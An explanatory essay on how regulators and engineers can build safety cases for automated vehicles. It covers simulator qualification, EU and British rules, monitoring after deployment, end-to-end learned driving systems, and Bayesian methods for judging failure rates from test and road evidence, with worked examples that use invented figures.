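Simulation will probably supply most of the scenarios in these safety cases, so an authority needs a way to decide which simulated results to believe. As in the FDA's guidance on simulated patients, that depends on the decision the results will inform. The car industry already treats other test tools this way. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for functional safety, requires developers to specify what they will use a tool for and show that it is fit for that use.

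A newer specification, ISO/PAS 34506, deals specifically with simulators for automated driving. DIN's *ISO/DPAS 34506* (2026) lists a July draft on the "qualification of virtual test environments", and ISO published the specification in November. It covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how engineers use it.

Performance is the easiest of these to check. In this example, which uses invented figures, a team measures a car's braking distance on dry asphalt and repeats the tests in a simulator. The team decided in advance to accept errors of up to 5%.

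| Speed | Measured distance | Simulated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.5 m | 4.4 m | −2% |
| 50 km/h | 12.4 m | 12.1 m | −2% |
| 70 km/h | 24.4 m | 23.6 m | −3% |

The simulator passes, but every error makes the car look slightly better than it is, and the error seems to grow with speed. The team should therefore add a few per cent to its simulated distances and measure again before relying on the simulator at 130 km/h.

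Suppose the safety case claims that the car, driving at 50 km/h at night, stops for a pedestrian in dark clothes. If braking starts 0.3 seconds after detection, the car covers 4.2 metres before braking and another 12.4 metres while braking, so it has to detect the person at least 16.6 metres away. In the simulator, the camera system detects the person at 30 metres, and the car stops well short of them. If the real system detects the person only at 15 metres, the car hits them at about 18 km/h.

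The braking comparison could not have revealed this. The simulated braking distance was wrong by 30 centimetres at this speed, while the simulated detection distance was wrong by 15 metres. To support the claim, the team would have to stage night-time encounters with dummies, recreate them in the simulator and compare the detection distances. A good match on average would not be enough, because the simulator could still miss the late detections that cause collisions. For example, the real system might detect the dummy too late in three of 60 encounters, while the simulated one never does.

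The simulator's development and use matter because a good comparison can go out of date or fail to cover the scenario being run. If the simulator's makers change the tyre model a month later, the table describes an older version. An engineer can also run the pedestrian scenario in a simulator that the team has qualified only for braking, and the result will look just as convincing.

### The EU's earlier rules and Britain's draft principles

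The EU regulated fully automated vehicles before the UN did, through Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which at first covered only vehicles built in small series. Its recitals on EUR-Lex list much the same elements as R185, including a safety management system, traffic scenarios, criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", and data from cars in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring R185 into its type-approval system.

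Unlike the UN texts, the EU regulation as adopted in 2022 includes an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, or a bit more than a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating it directly would take 30 million hours without a death, which is 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. The criterion therefore cannot serve as a test before release, but an assessor can use it to see how far the direct evidence falls short and how much the rest of the safety case must make up.

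Britain considered a numerical target and decided against one. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must take account of a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten draft principles for consultation and sets the standard at that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The department says it did not add a number because Britain has no large driverless fleet to provide the data, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the cars on the road in the first place.

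The draft instead describes how cars should behave, such as obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. Waymo's cars failed at both while keeping a good injury record, so a crash target could miss failures that the principles cover. Examiners can also test behaviour before release. The British driving-test agency has helped adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch authority RDW is considering an assessment based on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

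The weak point is the department's belief that a fleet of cars that behave this way will be as safe as careful drivers. RAND's objection to driving tests for self-driving cars applies here too. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who handles 20 junctions will also recognise a fallen motorcyclist, but a neural network may not.

The tenth principle is meant to make comparisons with human drivers fairer. The data should come from similar places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Nobody has mileage figures for such drivers, but having them would answer the objection that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers.

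### Monitoring after approval

Eriksson (2026) objects that the approval process now continues on public roads, with the public as test subjects. That is a fairly accurate description. The adults who tried an experimental insulin controller had agreed to join a trial, and staff were there to treat them. A cyclist who meets a newly approved car has not agreed to take part and may not know that the manufacturer is still collecting evidence about the car.

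Regulators answer that some of the evidence, such as a death rate, cannot exist before the cars are deployed. The British department adds that a stricter standard would delay whatever safety benefits the cars bring. Even organisations that speak for road users accept part of this argument. Consumer Reports supports monitoring after deployment, and FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

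This justifies monitoring, but it doesn't settle how many people a company may expose to the risk while the evidence comes in. Suppose a new system causes 5.45 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the rate for human drivers, and the authority needs two months to notice and react. In that time, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cause an average of 0.2 deaths, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause about 20. Monitoring therefore protects people much better when the fleet starts small and grows only as the reports come in.

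The reports also have to contain the right information. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven with the system on, because three crashes in one million miles is 30 times the rate of three in 30 million. It also wants to know whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether someone was assisting it remotely.

Learning from crashes is slow, so regulators are also considering "leading" indicators, such as near misses. A European Commission paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two of them on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so 83% of the time. Such indicators would warn an authority sooner about a car that follows too closely, but neither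 would flag a car driving alone through a closed lane.

The manufacturer sends its reports to the authorities. If the authorities keep them as confidential as RDW kept Tesla's documents, the people who bear the risk will not see the results, which would make Eriksson's objection considerably stronger.

### Driving systems that are learned from end to end

Many automated cars use separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model turns sensor inputs into driving decisions. The UN has not yet decided whether such a system needs requirements of its own. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), the associations of carmakers and suppliers asked in December 2025 for clarification of a statement on the use of artificial intelligence in the draft of GTR 26. In October 2026, Japan was still proposing that the drafting group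 identify the issues with end-to-end systems, then discuss possible specific requirements, and only then consider amendments.

Japan is concerned that people have limited insight into how an end-to-end model decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Such a model can also make the simulator harder to correct, as the pedestrian example shows. With separate programs, engineers can measure the distance at which the car detects a person and adjust the simulator to match. An end-to-end model may never report a detection, so they can only compare complete stops. The simulated images must then be realistic enough for every test, including braking tests.

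The Netherlands has instead proposed an audited "AI management system" that would cover data, training, testing, updates and monitoring. It would add no technical tests for particular products, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. That would suit companies that retrain often, but it would also require a lot of trust in procedures, since retraining can change any part of an end-to-end model's behaviour. The FDA's change control plans are a stricter version of this idea, because the manufacturer has to agree the tests for later versions in advance.

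Voluntary standards already go into more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, including the training data and the argument that the trained system is safe. UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues chose for their obstacle detector, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including its learned components. Neither standard sets a failure rate that a learned driver must meet.

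Britain's draft principles leave out explainability, which the department thinks other parts of its framework can handle better. The UN's terms of reference for the next phase call for technology-neutral rules, which may make it awkward to write requirements for one kind of software. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so manufacturers may well seek approval for the first end-to-end systems under the general rules.

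## How much confidence different kinds of evidence give together

The UN rules require a manufacturer to combine simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring, but they do not specify how much confidence the combination justifies. One way to estimate this is to express the pre-deployment evidence as a degree of belief, then calculate how much a clean record in operation should change it.

Suppose an assessor has studied a system's design, proofs and simulations and is 90% sure that it will never fail. If it does have a fault, it will fail on average once in 1,000 demands. (A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as one trip or one braking manoeuvre.) The system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. A faultless system would always manage this, and a faulty one would manage it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

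0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96

The assessor's belief that the system has no fault passes 95% after about 750 demands, while the failure-free bound needs 3,000 to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The assessor's 95% is the probability that this particular system has no fault, and it depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 2,900 demands, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the earlier evidence.

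The weak point of this example is the invented failure rate for a faulty system. If the fault caused a failure once in 10,000 demands, 1,000 clean demands would raise the belief from 0.90 to just 0.91. Assessors rarely know how often an undiscovered fault would cause a failure.

### The least favourable prior

A full calculation needs a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate was believed to be before the test. A common shortcut is to pick a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that this adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that the result depends heavily on them when a test produces few failures or none. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the lowest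 confidence in the claim while remaining consistent with those beliefs.

In their driving example, the developer aims for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human one, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car has reached this goal. The claim to be shown is more modest: the car's rate is no higher than the human rate p. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities. Either the car only just reached the goal, or its rate is barely above p, because driving takes longest to expose a car that is only slightly too dangerous. So:

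confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it takes 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.5, so an assessor with weaker beliefs than that should ask for more driving than Kalra and Paddock did. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the death rate is below the goal, because the assessor hasn't said how likely such rates are.

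If one death occurs along the way, the same method raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas Kalra and Paddock's figure rises only from 275 to 435 million. The large increase comes from the assessor's third statement, that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the good car at that floor, where a death so early would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts overwhelmingly against the car being good. The choice of floor hardly affects the requirement when there are no deaths, but after one death, a floor of 10⁻¹² would lower it to about 0.9 billion miles.

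Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for estimating an average failure rate gives too much confidence when reused for a claim about an upper limit. Attempts to use coarse data cautiously can also produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. In one of their examples, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor can't tell how many dangers the monitor missed.

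### Where a prior for a learned policy could come from

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference among its methods and notes that this method could make road testing feasible for a developer who already has fairly high confidence. But 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to require before the car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest three possible sources of such confidence.

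Engineers can use ordinary methods to verify a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning. Such a monitor works best where the dangers are simple. To make a car 100 times safer than human drivers in city traffic, the monitor would have to recognise nearly every danger, and its coverage would still depend on the controller it checks.

Another kind of evidence is the track record of similar systems. An assessor would ask how many of the systems that passed the same checks later turned out to have dangerous faults. Railway engineers can begin to answer this for software written with the B method, which has run metros for decades. Few machine-learned driving systems have been in service long enough to provide such a record, and their developers use different methods.

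The third is simulation. By the 3/p rule, about 27.5 billion simulated miles without a death would support a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Simulating that many miles is feasible, since Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion by 2020. But if the assessor sees a 20% chance that the simulator leaves out an important hazard, running it for longer does not reduce that chance.

Zhao and colleagues advise against judging whether a car is safe by extrapolating the falling rate at which safety drivers take over. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the software improves. Improvement across earlier versions also doesn't show that the latest update continued the trend.

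Whatever the source of the evidence, the remaining doubt usually matters more than the claimed failure rate, as in Strigini's example of newly certified airliners. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds that proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would leave the risk in early operation practically unchanged.

A "backup claim", which Strigini recommends, does reduce it. In the airliner example, 90% confidence in 10⁻⁷ and a rate of 10⁻² otherwise gave a risk of about 10⁻³. Suppose that separate evidence, for example about a fallback controller, would support 10⁻⁴ in nine out of ten cases where the main claim is wrong:

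0.90 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is nine times lower, although the main claim is no stronger than before. British regulators relied on something similar for the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. They were willing to accept a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, but were not confident enough in 10⁻⁴.

### Extending operation a little at a time

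*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can establish how safe a self-driving car is, but there is no good case for deploying at that scale until its safety is established. The solution is to claim less at each stage. In the first month, the evidence only needs to show that the next few months are likely to pass without a serious failure, not that the fleet will be safe for 30 years.

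*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that confidence in an airliner can be built in stages. An airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already flown more than 62 million times. The test flights cannot support a claim about that many flights, but together with evidence about the design, they may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months. If those months go well, they support a claim about the next six months of a larger fleet.

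*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far operation can be extended after a period without failures. It starts from 90% confidence that the system will never fail, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if the system does have a fault. After any period without a failure, there is then at least 94% confidence that the system will get through five times as much operation without one.

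After 1,000 trips with no failures, for example, this covers the next 5,000. The most dangerous possibility is a system that fails about once in 2,800 trips. It had a 70% chance of completing the first 1,000 without a failure, so the record is only weak evidence against it, but it will probably fail during the next 5,000. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably get through the next 5,000 too.

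For 95% confidence, the multiple drops from five to about three. The length of time this covers depends on how the fleet's size changes. If it stays the same, one clean year supports another three. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so after one clean year the fleet covers three times its past distance in one more year. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a multiple of five, five clean years support another 7.2 years for a steadily growing fleet, but only 4.5 if the factory then quadruples its output.

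Suppose the developer of the first test cars is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents during the tests. This again gives a multiple of three. Under the plan, one car might drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Together they will have completed 13 car-months, which supports another 39. The nine cars will use these up in 4.3 months.

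A single accident invalidates the argument, because it refutes the belief that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But a large fleet of acceptable cars will eventually have an accident, and the method doesn't yet include a way to continue after one. It also assumes that the vehicle and the way people use it don't change. A car that receives new software every month breaks this assumption, though a self-driving lorry in a mine may meet it for years.

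### A new city or a new season

Waymo's move from city streets to freeways broke this assumption. The old record may still provide some evidence, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse.

Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers there. The developer wants to make the same claim about city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, the car doesn't need to drive any more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles in B. If the assessor is 80% sure, that figure rises to 170 million.

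The last figure is far above the 69 million miles that were enough in A, where the car had no record, because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the car had reached its goal in A but has said only that it is probably no worse in B than in A. More clean miles in A can even weaken the case for the car in B. The least favourable prior includes a small chance that the car is nearly perfect in A and too dangerous in B, and a very long clean record in A makes this seem more likely because it eliminates most of the alternatives.

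An assessor can avoid part of this problem by stating a belief about the new conditions directly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this approach to a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will continue there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 in summer.

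That exchange rate is poor, even though the car in the example moves to easier conditions. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The paper uses this difference to justify the 90%, but the percentages don't determine that number. Fewer adverse scenarios would not help, for instance, if low summer sun blinded the cameras in a way that rain does not.

### When accident-free driving makes the prediction worse

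All of these calculations use one failure rate for each city or season. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) gives each operating condition its own rate and also treats the share of driving in each condition as uncertain. In an example with invented figures for five conditions, the car looks more dangerous after 500 miles without an accident than it did before.

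The table shows how this happens. The overall rates in the last row follow from Popov's figures.

| Condition | Expected share of driving, before → after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the most dangerous) | 10% → 23% | 6.6 → 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% → 22% | 2.5 → 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% → 25% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% → 18% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% → 13% | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| All driving | 100% | 2.29 → 2.45 |

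The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, as expected after an accident-free test. But the test cars drove a quarter of their miles in the most dangerous condition, so the estimated share of driving in that condition rises sharply. As a result, confidence that the overall rate is at most two accidents per 1,000 miles falls from 0.41 to 0.36. The same confidence rises to 0.56 in a calculation that uses a single rate for all conditions, and to 0.54 under conservative Bayesian inference. Popov therefore doubts that conservative Bayesian inference is really conservative.

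Whether the pessimism is justified depends on why the cars drove where they did. If they went wherever customers sent them, the miles are good evidence about future use. If engineers chose difficult roads, the miles are weak evidence about where customers will go, so the expected shares should stay as they were, and the overall rate falls to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. The truth is also probably somewhere between the assumption in Popov's model, that a clean record in one condition is no evidence about the others, and the assumption behind a single rate, that every mile counts equally for all conditions.

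The separate rates are useful even without this surprising result. After the 500 miles, a car that drives only in the first condition has an expected rate of 4.7, nearly twice the average. Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025) similarly points out that a claim can be true of a fleet but false for the vehicles in its hardest conditions. Popov looked for real data to test the method, but the American, British and German accident databases were not detailed enough.

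### Two arguments with one weak point

Safety cases often support one claim with several arguments, in the hope that one will hold if another fails. This helps less if the arguments can fail for the same reason.

Suppose that each argument has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, two arguments are both wrong with a probability of 1%. Now suppose that both rely on the same simulator, which has a 5% chance of leaving out something crucial. To keep the doubt about each argument at 10%, let each also have a 5.3% chance of a mistake of its own. The chance that both are wrong is then:

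0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

| Number of arguments | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, if they share the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third argument of this kind would add almost no confidence. Halving the doubt about the simulator would bring the figure for two arguments down to 2.8%, and no number of further arguments could bring it that low.

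A list of hazards can cause the same problem. If the list omits closed freeway ramps, the simulated scenarios, track tests and road-test plan may all leave them out too, and their results will agree even though none of them covered that hazard.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled one argument based on tests, with an "oracle" deciding whether each answer is right, and another based on a proof that the program meets its specification. The arguments look very different, but both depend partly on people having understood correctly what the program should do, so a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt remaining after the tests to a third. In others, a successful proof lowered overall confidence.

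An invented case of 1,000 programs, 800 of them safe, shows one way this can happen. One in ten of the safe programs and one in ten of the unsafe ones have a requirement that is too weak, so the oracle that follows it accepts every answer. Among the rest, the tests catch 95% of the unsafe programs. Proofs succeed for 90% of the programs with a weak requirement, because it is easy to satisfy. When the requirement is sound, proofs succeed for none of the unsafe programs and only 30% of the safe ones, because the tool often runs out of time.

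| Programs | Total | Pass the tests | Pass the tests and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, sound requirement | 720 | 720 | 216 |
| Safe, weak requirement | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Unsafe, sound requirement | 180 | 9 | 0 |
| Unsafe, weak requirement | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| **Share that is safe** | **80%** | **96.5%** | **94.1%** |

The clean test and the easy proof are both favourable results, yet the proof lowers confidence in the program. An easy proof suggests that the requirement may be weak, which makes the clean test less convincing. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The worry seems reasonable for neural networks, where verification tools often time out on demanding properties. The remedy is to check the requirement separately, for example by confirming that the proof fails for a program with a known fault.

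### What a count of passed scenarios shows

Passing 10,000 simulated scenarios is, by itself, weak evidence about a car's accident rate. Popov criticises generating many synthetic scenarios from a few real ones and treating success in them as proof of safety. Without a statistical argument, nobody can use the result to estimate expected injuries or deaths. In a 2025 paper that Salako and Muhammad cite, Zhao and others call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, for estimating the remaining risk and for claims about how realistic the simulation is.

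The rule for stopping matters because a team can keep trying until it gets the result it needs. Suppose the car fails in one scenario in 1,000. It has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random scenarios without a failure. If the team makes a change and starts again after each failed attempt, but none of the changes helps, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%. A report that mentions only the final run would look like good evidence. The team should fix the number of scenarios in advance and report every attempt.

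The remaining risk depends largely on situations outside the test set. Suppose the scenarios represent 99.9% of the situations that the car will meet, and it handles all of those perfectly. If it crashes in 1% of the others, it still crashes once in 100,000 situations. Passing more scenarios of the familiar kinds doesn't lower that rate. To support the figure of 99.9%, the team could take 3,000 situations at random from real driving and check that the test set covers every one. This applies the failure-free bound again, to the test set instead of the car. The check also requires clear rules for when a scenario covers a real situation, since a tester could match almost any situation to a vaguely described scenario.

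### Looking for reasons to doubt

The calculations so far take the assessor's beliefs as given. Critics of safety cases argue that the people who write them tend to become too confident, because their job is to argue that the system is safe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave suggested keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to change what people look for when they write them.

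Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 separately written programs, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that supports this and overlook evidence against it. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. For example, a team trying to support a claim that a car handles closed lanes safely might drive it past 300 ordinary closures, while a team trying to refute the claim would look for the closures most likely to confuse the car.

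Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes this search part of the safety case. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and they expect the case to record each one and how the team dealt with it. One defeater for the closed-lane claim might be that every simulated closure has an unbroken row of cones, while real crews leave gaps for lorries. The team would record this doubt, stage closures with gaps and add the results. If the car drives into the closed lane, the claim is false and the team has to change the software or restrict where the car may go. If the car stays out, a later reviewer can still judge whether the gaps were wide enough for a fair test.

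Such a record can also show when arguments share an assumption. If "the simulator may leave out late detections" appears under three arguments, the assessor knows not to count them as three independent reasons for confidence.

The case for recording doubts rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Researchers could test the practice by giving two groups of reviewers the same safety case with known flaws, asking only one group to record doubts, and comparing how many flaws each group finds. The practice can also become a formality if a team records only the doubts it can easily dismiss. An outside reviewer who gains nothing from approval is more likely to raise the difficult ones.

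Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. An assessor who is 90% sure of a claim could then compare that figure with the share of similar claims that held up in service.
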